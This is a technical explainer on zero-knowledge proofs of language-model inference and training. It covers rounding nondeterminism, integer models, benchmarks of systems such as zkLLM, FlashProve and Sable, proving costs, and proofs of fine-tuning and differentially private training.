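Ordinary neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, $100 + 0.4$ rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101.

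A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and the way it splits them can vary. A server usually handles several customers' requests together, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the number of requests in the group can change the order of additions, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that a single chip typically repeats its own results for the same operation, but that successive generations of Nvidia chips round differently inside their matrix circuits, in ways Nvidia has not officially documented.

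These differences are tiny, but they can change what a model writes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that if two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a small error can decide between them. All later tokens depend on that choice. Engineers can write GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. *DiFR* (2025) reports that such programs remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but that real services mix chips and software versions.

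A developer could fix the order of additions and prove every floating-point rounding. Yoon and colleagues estimated how long this would take for one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B processing a single token. They timed an existing floating-point method on a small part of each matrix multiplication and scaled up to get 33.9 hours. Proving the same multiplications in integers took 95 seconds, less than a thousandth as long. The floating-point version is slow because each operation needs extra equations to align the numbers and round the result. A better method might narrow the gap.

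Most provers therefore rewrite the network as an integer model, in which every rounding follows a fixed rule and addition gives the same total in any order. The proof then covers only the integer model. The floating-point original will sometimes give different outputs, so an honest provider has to serve customers the same integer model it proves. An auditor should also test the integer model, since it can behave differently from the original.

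How different it is depends on the design. Solberg compared his integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and with two common ways of compressing models to 8 bits:

| Version | Increase in perplexity | Same next token as the original | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
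| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Provable integer model | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The exam scores fall by only a point or so, but the model's first choice of token changes at about one position in seven. For some audits, that matters more than the scores. One way to test whether a model was trained on a text is to look at the tokens it gave the lowest probabilities. Yoon and colleagues identified the fifth of positions where Llama-3.1-8B gave the actual token the lowest probability, then did the same for integer versions of the model. A 16-bit version picked 98 percent of the same positions as the original, but a 12-bit version picked only 76 percent.

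Higher precision adds almost no proving time until the numbers become too large for the field. For GPT-2 Small, Yoon and colleagues needed about 104 seconds for a proof with 16-bit weights and 103 seconds with 8-bit ones. But in a 31-bit field, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers already reaches about a quarter of the prime. If a sum passed the prime, it would wrap around, and the prover could get a false result accepted. Solberg avoids this by proving limits on the size of every quantity. He found that using 12-bit numbers for the comparisons between tokens would remove about 37 percent of the increase in perplexity. He estimates that the extra steps needed to keep those numbers within bounds would raise proving time by 30 percent at 4,096 tokens and 68 percent at 16,384.

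### Six proving programs compared

Xia and colleagues ran six publicly available programs and sorted their running time into categories such as sumcheck, lookups and commitments. zkLLM and DeepProve prove inference, VeriLoRA proves low-rank fine-tuning, and VeriDP proves that small networks were trained with noise added to protect privacy. Expander and ZKTorch each proved a single block of a model. The team compared the share of time spent in each category because the programs use different fields and levels of precision.

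| Program and task | Notable shares of proving time |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | Recomputing the model over the field, 44%; opening, 26% |
| VeriLoRA, model of 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | Opening commitments, 47% |
| VeriLoRA, same model, 2,048 tokens | Opening commitments, 26% |
| DeepProve, model of 270 million weights on a GPU | Sumcheck and lookups that its timers cannot separate, 45–63% |
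| Expander, one transformer block | Sumcheck, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one block | Making commitments, 56% |

In VeriDP, commitments took almost no time. No single improvement would speed up all six programs, and the most useful improvement can change when the same program receives a longer input.

In VeriLoRA's tests on a model with seven billion weights, opening the commitments to the original weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, because the weights are the same in both cases. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shorter input and 54.6 seconds for the longer one. The original weights therefore account for a smaller share of the opening time as the input grows, and a developer can spread that fixed time over more tokens by proving them together.

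Memory also limited the tests. A fine-tuning step for a model of 13 billion weights at 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes by the program's own count, so it did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Moving data took at most 8 percent of the time wherever the team measured it, so a shortage of memory tends to prevent a proof before it slows one down. Ordinary computer memory can run short too. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of it for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024, on a model with only 270 million weights.

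The measured overhead depends heavily on the task. Proving one layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running that layer normally on the same GPU. For VeriLoRA, proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long, well above the factor of about 1,000 its developers report. Verification is not always quick either, taking up to 47 seconds for a VeriLoRA proof.

The three programs built for whole language models, zkLLM, DeepProve and VeriLoRA, all combine sumcheck with elliptic-curve commitments. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based program that could prove a whole large language model, but the six programs they examined did not include Solberg's, which is hash-based and does so.

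### What better engineering can remove

Small fields reduce the slowdown from unusual arithmetic, because a 31-bit number fits in one machine word. Per weight and token, Solberg's program is 40 to 64 times faster than the published figure for zkLLM, which uses a field of about 255 bits. Part of that gain comes from his GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores, and from the fact that his proofs do not hide the weights. Small fields do not reduce the number of values in the witness.

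If a developer ran its service on a suitable integer model from the start, the AI circuits in its chips could produce the witness while computing the answers. This would avoid most of the recomputation that took up to 44 percent of zkLLM's time. Xia and colleagues list this among open problems. Researchers do not yet know whether such number formats would preserve accuracy in training as well as in use.

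Reusing commitments helps when the weights stay the same. A provider can commit to a model once, on release, and use that commitment for every answer. It still has to open the commitment in each proof, but it can merge many openings into a few. Solberg's program took 2.7 times as long to prove four inputs of 4,096 tokens together as to prove one. Ordinary training benefits much less, because each step changes all the weights.

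Special hardware can speed up individual operations enormously. Some of the designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed claim to run hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. The gain for a complete proof is usually much smaller. If an operation takes a fraction $f$ of the time and hardware makes it $s$ times faster, the whole proof becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}.$$

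Opening commitments took 26 percent of VeriLoRA's proving time at 2,048 tokens, so even a chip that opened them instantly would make the whole proof only 1.35 times faster. The Chimera system made sumcheck about eight times faster, but complete proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

Only three of the twenty hardware designs in the review had been tested on neural networks, all of them image models, and only one of the twenty sped up producing the witness. Nine focused on operations that matter most in older kinds of proof. A chip built for today's methods may also be outdated by the time it is ready, which is a reason to prefer programmable chips or the AI chips that developers already own.

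Software changes can also save less time than expected. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, but the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes slowed other steps. While testing, they also noticed that the version of the code they used accepted proofs even after someone altered the weights, because it did not tie the weight values to the claim. A regulator comparing proving times should first check that the faster program proves the right statement.

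Engineering can't remove all the overhead, because the prover has to run the model and then process every value in the witness. Solberg's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on his own software. A provider would more likely run an 8-bit floating-point version on a well-optimised server, and compared with that, the proofs take about 90 times as long at 4,096 tokens.

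## Proofs of inference and what they cost

Whether a provider can tolerate an overhead of 90 depends on what it has to prove and how often. Proofs of inference are particularly well suited to checking whether the model people are using is the one that somebody tested or approved.

### What the proof certifies

Solberg writes the claim as

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ a random seed that the server did not choose, and $W$ the weights behind a published commitment. $F$ is the integer model's program, including every rounding. The verifier knows everything except $W$.

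The proof shows that the committed model gives this reply to this prompt, not that a particular chip ran the model at a particular time. That difference doesn't matter to a customer, who gets the committed model's reply either way, but it matters a lot to an inspector who wants to know what a data centre was doing on a given day.

To show that customers' replies come from the model a safety institute tested, the developer has to attach proofs to the test replies as well. If it attaches proofs only after release, it could have given the institute a more cautious model than the one it released.

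Anthropic released its own proof system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists four uses the company proposes. Independent evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested, and regulators could enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. A customer could detect that an attacker had taken over a server and was altering replies. A software company could prove that a particular model had carried out a security review.

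The rule about approved models is hard to enforce because it covers every reply. A provider could serve an unapproved model to some customers and not make proofs for those replies. To detect this, the regulator would need reports from the customers or some other record of all the traffic.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A commitment changes if a single weight changes, so a developer that fixes a minor fault needs a new commitment. Requiring a new approval each time will lead developers to put off useful fixes, but the old approval means little if they are free to replace the commitment without one.

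Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). This is a more distant use. A provider might prove a million replies to account for its chips' time, but the proofs would not show which chips produced the replies or what the other chips were doing.

### The fall in cost since 2024

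In 2024, the zkLLM system could prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but only once per model. Proving was much faster than the 46 minutes per token that South and colleagues needed in the same year for a far smaller model.

Two other systems worked on much smaller models and ran on ordinary processors. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a prover that took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2. The paper does not state how many tokens this covered, but Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that it was 32. DeepProve covers a whole generated reply in one proof, which avoids proving the growing text again for every new token.

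Attestable, a start-up, announced its system in August 2026 along with $20 million of funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its measurements "alpha results" and limits inputs to 16,000 tokens for now. The company has not published its code. For VerInf, an earlier system, this section relies on a comparison in Anthropic's report, which gives a time of 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the model Anthropic used.

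The FlashProve figures in the table come partly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Sable is Solberg's system. The times leave out the one-off commitment to the weights.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens and proving time | Overhead and baseline | Hides the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 2,048 in 803 s | 249–341 times one layer's normal run on the same GPU | Yes | Solberg; Xia and colleagues |
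| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | Probably 32 in 21.8 s | – | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 174 per minute | – | Presented as zero-knowledge | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 per minute | – | Presented as zero-knowledge | Xia and colleagues |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | – | 1,000 in 14.3 hours | – | – | Infobae |
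| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53–77 per second | – | Yes, according to the company | Xia and colleagues; Infobae |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 24 × 1,024 in 223 s | 72–94 times prompt processing with vLLM, per GPU | Yes | Solberg; Help Net Security |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 in 92.5 s | 50 times its own engine; about 90 times SGLang | No | Solberg |

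To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

$$\frac{803\ \text{s}}{13 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}048} \approx 30 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{s},$$

or 30 picoseconds per weight and token. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the weights that each token uses, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5. Attestable's published speeds work out at about 0.4 to 0.6. Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from faster GPUs, but three separate teams have arrived at similar costs, and two of them have released code that anyone can run. That is fairly good evidence that the fall is real, even though nearly all the figures come from the systems' own developers.

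The measure works less well for small models and for mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts contains many alternative sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the weights go unused for that token. Sable's proof for one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens, nearly as long as for the ordinary 32-billion-weight model, although each token used only 3.3 billion weights. That comes to 6.3 picoseconds per token for each weight used. The prover still had to commit to all 30 billion weights, and the attention steps were no smaller.

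### The estimate of 23 days per reply

Papers from 2025 describe the overhead of proofs of inference as prohibitive. *VeriLLM* (2025) puts it at several orders of magnitude above ordinary inference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that with zkLLM, a single 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check.

They start from zkLLM's two times for the 13-billion-weight model, 986 and 803 seconds, and treat the longer one as the time to make a proof and the shorter one as the time to check it. They then multiply both by 2,000, once for each token:

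$$986\ \text{s} \times 2{,}000 \approx 23\ \text{days}, \qquad 803\ \text{s} \times 2{,}000 \approx 18.6\ \text{days}.$$

The 986 seconds were the time to commit to the weights, which a provider does once per model rather than for each token. The 803 seconds were the time to make a single proof covering 2,048 tokens, and don't include the time to check it.

The prover doesn't have to start again for each new token, so multiplying by the length of the reply doesn't make sense. A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. But once the reply is finished, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's scores at every position, and the prover can check each token against the scores at the position just before it. Ong and colleagues use the same fact to check a finished reply in one pass.

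A 48-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply would fit into one of zkLLM's passes, so the proof should have taken about 13 minutes. The published estimate is too high by a factor of roughly 2,500. (The developers of zkLLM built it to prove one pass, so somebody would have had to add the check on each token, but this is a small part of the work.)

The mistake made little difference to the conclusion in 2025, because 13 minutes is also too long to wait for a chatbot's proof. Another preprint from that year reported 150 seconds per token for a model with eight billion weights on one processor core, which would be about three and a half days for 2,000 tokens, although noze points out that the preprint described no experimental setup. *VeriLLM*'s "several orders of magnitude" was a reasonable summary of the systems of the time. By November 2026, the best systems had reduced the overhead to about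 two orders of magnitude, measured against fast commercial software.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The prover loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory if the host computer has about 290 gigabytes of its own.

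The prover reaches its 110 tokens per second by handling 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each at once. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a checking method that needs less computation, which happens to share the model's name, reports a proving time of 58.8 seconds for a single request. In a full batch, each request uses only 9.3 seconds of GPU time, but all 24 customers wait nearly four minutes for their proofs. A provider would therefore have to send the reply first and the proof later.

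Each proof is 18.8 megabytes, for a text of perhaps four kilobytes. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so extra threads hardly help. This is slow compared with running the model normally on a GPU, which the overhead figures imply takes only about a tenth of a second for the same text. But the person checking the proof needs neither the secret weights nor a GPU.

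Before proving anything, the provider commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes. To keep the weights hidden, the provider can use this commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests, and must then make a new one. One GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a thousand GPUs would reach it in under two days. Even then, the computing time for new commitments would be negligible for a large service. Replacing commitments would be a bigger problem for the regulator, because a commitment that hides the weights well also hides whether they have changed. An approval scheme would need an extra proof that the old and new commitments contain the same model.

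By default, a FlashProve proof covers the choice of one token. It shows that the committed model ranks a certain token highest after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. A provider using this setting would need 300 proofs for a 300-token reply.

Another setting checks every token of a finished reply in one proof. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, writes that the developers found no measurable difference in speed. But to accept replies from an ordinary floating-point service, this setting has to accept tokens that the integer model did not rank highest. When Anthropic's team compared 192 such replies with the integer model's first choices, none matched at every position.

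That result is less surprising than it sounds. On two sets of test texts, FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original about the next token at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Even at the lower rate, and treating positions as independent, the chance that 100 tokens in a row all agree is

$$(1 - 0.068)^{100} \approx 0.0009.$$

A lenient check may let a dishonest provider manipulate a reply or substitute another model. If a policy accepted any of the model's three most probable tokens at each step, the provider could choose among $3^{300}$ versions of a 300-token reply, and a cheaper model from the same family might often pass. How strongly a lenient proof identifies the model depends on how rarely other models pass, which someone would have to measure.

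FlashProve also does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use. The strict setting works only if the provider always serves the top-ranked token. The customer's proof would still be valid if the provider cut a reply short, for example to remove a warning from the end.

The system handles only mixture-of-experts models and text of up to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than a typical long conversation. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, which this version does not address.

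The developers have been unusually careful about soundness. They used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. This effort is worthwhile because Xia and colleagues found a version of zkLLM's code that accepted proofs after someone had altered the weights.

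The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and a set of running programs. Anthropic does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The prover has no formal guarantee, but a bug there is less serious unless it leaks weights, because a sound verifier rejects whatever the prover gets wrong.

Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The company describes the repository as an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced any plan to use the system for Claude. The demonstration concealed weights that anyone can download from Meta. A developer with secret weights would be taking a larger risk, and so far none has reported doing so. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), other researchers aim to extend the approach to proofs of full replies for commercial services.

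### Sable

Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve but does not keep the model secret. One proof covers every generated token, the random choices used to pick the tokens, and the rule that ended the reply. The customer contributes a random number to the seed, so the provider cannot try many seeds and keep the reply it likes best. Proving a reply made by random sampling did not take measurably longer than proving one made from top-ranked tokens.

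For a longer text of 16,384 tokens, Sable proved Qwen2.5-32B's inference in 398 seconds on a single GPU. Dividing the same number of tokens among four separate texts cut the time to 253 seconds, because it left less attention computation to prove.

Anyone who downloads the public weights of Qwen2.5 can recompute Sable's commitment and confirm that it belongs to that model. The same commitment works for any number of proofs. Sable therefore suits a customer who pays a hosting company to run a particular open model and suspects that the company has substituted a smaller one.

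The leaks that rule out Sable for secret weights also affect customers. When one proof covers several customers' requests, everyone who receives it may learn the other customers' prompts, so the more efficient batched proofs are suitable only when all the requests in a batch come from the same customer.

The proofs are also large. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, and sizes ranged from 106 to 477 megabytes across all the models Solberg tested. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. Solberg considers this acceptable for an auditor who checks it once, but not for every chatbot reply.

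Solberg plans to solve this by proving that the verifier would accept the large proof, and sending the customer only this second, smaller proof. The second proof could also provide the missing secrecy, since the customer would never see the first. He estimates that the first round of compression would add about 10 percent to the work. He has built the part that proves the hashing steps, but not the rest or any of the zero-knowledge layers.

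Sable's rules also leave the integer model undefined for a few extreme internal values, to keep numbers from wrapping around. An honest prover that met one of these values would have to stop. Solberg found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 texts designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights could still search for a prompt that produces one, and a provider could use this possibility as an excuse for failing to produce a proof. If the model is open, the customer can run the prompt herself to check the excuse.

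Solberg works at a company, MoonMath.ai, and measured his own system, as Anthropic did. He published the code and the command that produces each table of results. The timings leave out about 24 minutes of setup on a new type of machine and a slower first proof each time the program starts.

### Why the overhead ratios do not compare

FlashProve's 72 to 94 and Sable's 50 are not directly comparable, because each figure depends at least as much on the ordinary run as on the proof.

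A GPU generates text much more slowly than it reads it, because it processes a prompt's tokens all at once but generates the reply one token at a time. The prover works on the finished text, so proving a token takes about the same work whether the customer or the model wrote it. Solberg's main test used prompts of 4,080 tokens and replies of only 16, and FlashProve's baseline is prompt processing alone. Both choices make the ordinary run fast, which raises the overhead of proving relative to it.

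With longer replies, the picture changes. Solberg timed ordinary inference for 4,096-token prompts with 512-token replies. At Sable's usual rate of 22.6 milliseconds per token, a proof of all 4,608 tokens would take about 104 seconds. The overhead then depends on which ordinary service one divides by:

| Ordinary service on the same GPU | GPU time per request | Overhead of a 104-second proof |
|---|---|---|
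| Solberg's integer engine, one request at a time | 19.8 s | 5 |
| Solberg's integer engine, 32 requests together | 2.4 s | 43 |
| SGLang with 8-bit floating point, 32 requests together | 1.4 s | 74 |

An overhead of 74 is much closer to what a commercial provider would face, because it would serve many customers at once with the fastest software available. An advertiser could still truthfully claim an overhead of 5.

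A slow baseline can also unintentionally make a system's overhead look smaller. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's overhead appears to be only 17 to 21 times. But Solberg's engine handles the experts inefficiently, so it generates text from this model five times more slowly than from the ordinary model of similar size. The proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone.

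FlashProve's ratio also adjusts for the number of GPUs. The ordinary service needed eight H100s to hold the model in memory and the prover used one, so Anthropic compared GPU time per token. This is a fair measure of cost, but it leaves out the 24 processor cores and the large host memory that the prover also needs. The ratio of 94 comes from the heaviest load tested, when the ordinary service was presumably using its GPUs most efficiently.

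Xia and colleagues warn that even the absolute times in such tables are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, precision, input length and security level. For the systems that run on CPUs, nobody has given a baseline that would be much use to a company running its models on GPUs. Absolute time for a stated model, text length and hardware is still a better guide than a ratio, because anyone can use it to estimate the cost in money.

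### What testing and serving would cost

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, at a GPU price of $2.50 an hour. A safety institute that wanted proofs for 1,000 test replies of that length would pay about $64 and need 26 hours of GPU time. That is far less than the wages of the people who design and interpret the tests. Proofs of inference are already affordable when the model is open and the auditor can handle large files.

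A provider serving a million such requests a day would need about 1,070 GPUs running continuously to prove them all, at a cost of $64,000 a day. Running the model with SGLang, without proofs, would take about 12. Some customers might pay 6 cents for certainty about a medical or legal answer, but few would pay it for every message. FlashProve's speed suggests that hiding the weights need not make proofs much more expensive, at least for short texts.

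The provider also has a cost that does not depend on the number of proofs. It has to serve the integer model to everybody, since it usually cannot know in advance which replies somebody will ask it to prove. With 32 requests at a time, Solberg's integer engine produced 213 tokens per second, including the time to read the prompts, and SGLang's 8-bit version produced 366. A provider using Solberg's engine would therefore need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for its whole service. Much of that gap comes from reading prompts, where SGLang has benefited from years of tuning, so better software could probably narrow it.

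## Proofs of training and what they cost

A proof of training has to cover every step of a run, which for a large run means a hundred thousand steps or more, whereas a proof of a finished reply has to cover only one pass through the model. The training proof also has to show that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced.

### What one training step involves

The smallest possible model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ from an input $x$. If the right answer is $y$, a common loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. Suppose the weight is 2 and the next training example has $x = 3$ and $y = 7$.

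In the forward pass, the model predicts 6, which is 1 too low. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss grows as the weight increases. Here the gradient is the error times the input, $-1 \times 3 = -3$. The update subtracts the gradient times a setting called the learning rate from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is $2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 2.3$, and the model now predicts 6.9.

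To prove this step, the developer has to show that:

1. the example (3, 7) is in the committed dataset and its turn had come;
2. the model's prediction for it is 6;
3. the gradient is −3;
4. the new weight is 2.3;
5. the step began with the weight that the previous step ended with.

In a language model, a layer multiplies a table $A$ of intermediate values by its weights $B$ to get $C = AB$. If $G$ holds the gradients for the entries of $C$, the backward pass computes

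$$G_A = G B^\top, \qquad G_B = A^\top G,$$

where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. The optimiser uses $G_B$ to change the layer's weights, and $G_A$ goes back to the layer before. Every matrix product in the forward pass therefore leads to two more, which is why the rule of thumb for training is six FLOP per weight per token rather than two. Sumcheck can prove all three products. Most language models train with the Adam optimiser or a variant of it, which keeps two running averages for each weight. The proof then has to carry three numbers per weight from one step to the next, and each update involves a square root and a division.

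The order of the data matters too. If the developer can choose the order, it could commit to a million licensed documents and train on only a chosen thousand. As with the visa lottery, the solution is to derive the order from a seed that the developer does not control. The same seed can supply the random starting weights and any random choices during training.

If each step had a separate proof, the regulator would receive a hundred thousand proofs. Developers can avoid this because checking a proof is itself a computation that they can prove. The proof for step 5 then shows both that step 5 is correct and that the proof for step 4 passes its check. The proof for step 4 does the same for step 3, and so on back to the start. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen, a system for image networks, folds its proofs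 this way so that their size does not grow with the number of steps. Folding saves the regulator a great deal of work but adds to the developer's, because each step now includes the check of an earlier proof.

### From logistic regression to image networks

Garg and colleagues built their 2023 system for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, so the model had only about a thousand weights. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), one training pass took 72 seconds, including the proof, which was 350 megabytes.

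Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, moved on to neural networks. One obstacle was ReLU, a function between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. It is trivial to compute but is not a sum or a product. For each input $z$, the prover in zkDL supplies the absolute value $|z|$ and a sign bit $s$, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. If $a$ is the output, and $g_a$ and $g_z$ are the gradients on either side of the function, the verifier needs three equations to hold:

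$$z = |z|(2s - 1), \qquad a = |z|\,s, \qquad g_z = g_a\,s.$$

For $z = -3$, the prover supplies 3 and 0. The equations then give $-3 = 3 \times (-1)$, an output of 0 and no gradient passed back. The verifier uses a random multiplier to combine the three equations into one, as a lookup argument does to combine each table row into one number.

Because the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, it no longer has to prove the layers in order. It can stack similar matrices from different layers, and even from different training steps, and prove them all together. Using a graphics processor, Sun and colleagues proved an update to an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, computed on 64 small photographs, in less than a second.

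Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen in 2024 and tested it on a simplified version of the image-recognition network VGG-11 that also has about 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues put Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per step. Each step covers 16 images, so proving takes about 56 seconds per image, more than 3,000 times as long as with zkDL.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to prove a training step. VGG-11 applies the same weights to many patches of an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight than a network that uses each weight once. Kaizen's proof also has to cover the check of the previous proof, but this gives a regulator a single proof of between one and two megabytes for the entire run.

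### Fine-tuning language models

For models with billions of weights, researchers started with low-rank fine-tuning, also called LoRA. The developer trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a frozen matrix $W$ of the original model. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while two matrices of 4,096 by 8 contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The prover can commit to the original weights once for the whole run, but must still prove that the gradient was computed correctly back through every layer.

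*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to prove such steps for large language models, now called VeriLoRA. On one A100 GPU, proving a step that used a single training example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

These times leave out the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe the commitments as covering intermediate values, which change at every step, so this time probably applies to each step. That would bring the slowest model to over 13 minutes per example. When Xia and colleagues ran the program, a step for a model of 13 billion weights took 327 seconds with 2,048 tokens of text. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so this run was not an outside check.

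A modest fine-tuning job might have 1,000 steps with 64 examples in each. At 249 seconds per example, proving it would take one GPU about 184 days and cost roughly $11,000 at $2.50 an hour. The developer could store the adapter's weights after every step and then prove many steps in parallel, so 100 GPUs would finish in about two days. A hospital that paid a contractor to adapt a model to its patients' records might find this worth the money, especially if it suspected that the contractor had skipped some of the data.

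VeriLoRA would not settle that suspicion. Its protocol proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but it doesn't prove that it drew each batch of data according to any rule. It also produces separate proofs for each step.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called VFT that addresses both problems. The developer commits to its data and a list of sources, licences, preprocessing steps and quotas. The draw of training examples can be public, so that anyone can repeat it, or private, in which case a proof shows that the draw was proper without revealing which examples it picked. Counters inside the proof enforce the quotas, for example that no source supplies more than 5 percent of the examples in each pass through the data. The system then combines the proofs for individual training steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes,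 which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

VFT reportedly takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each step at 2,048 tokens, several times faster than VeriLoRA. But Xia and colleagues' comparison lists two to four GPUs for VFT and no model size, so we can't tell whether the method is faster or the model was just smaller. VFT's more useful contribution is making a data policy part of the proved statement, although the licence labels themselves can still be false.

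### Proving that training protected people's data

Some promises about training cannot be reliably checked by inspecting the finished model. Differential privacy is the clearest case. It limits how much any one person's record can influence a model by requiring that leaving the record out barely change the probability of producing any given set of weights.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes the training step in two ways, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out in formulas. The developer computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch and shortens any that are longer than a limit $C$:

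$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

It then adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, and divides by the number of examples. With $C = 1$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The shortening limits how much any single record can change the weights, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

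*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that an auditor who can only query the finished model cannot verify any guarantee of this kind. The guarantee concerns all the models that training might have produced, and the auditor sees only one. A developer that skipped the noise could have produced the same weights by chance.

A proof of training can settle the matter if it covers the source of the noise. A developer that picks its own random numbers could keep drawing until the noise was close to zero. But an auditor that knew the noise could subtract it and undo the protection. Both sides therefore have to contribute to the seed, and the developer's part has to stay secret, in the witness.

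*PAC to the Future* (2026) describes an early system, Confidential-DPproof, that lets developers prove they trained with DP-SGD while keeping the data and the model secret. Liang and colleagues report that such a proof can take on the order of 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A later system, VeriDP, takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core for networks of up to 11.2 million weights, and its main limit is memory. At 8.5 seconds each, one pass through 50,000 examples would take about five days.

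Developers could also change the training method to make it easier to verify. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives an algorithm for convex problems such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single valley. With $n$ records, the verifier needs only $n$ gradients and $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ noise values per weight. For a million records, that is 20 noise values per weight, while DP-SGD uses a new noise value for each weight at every step. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the result does not apply to language models.

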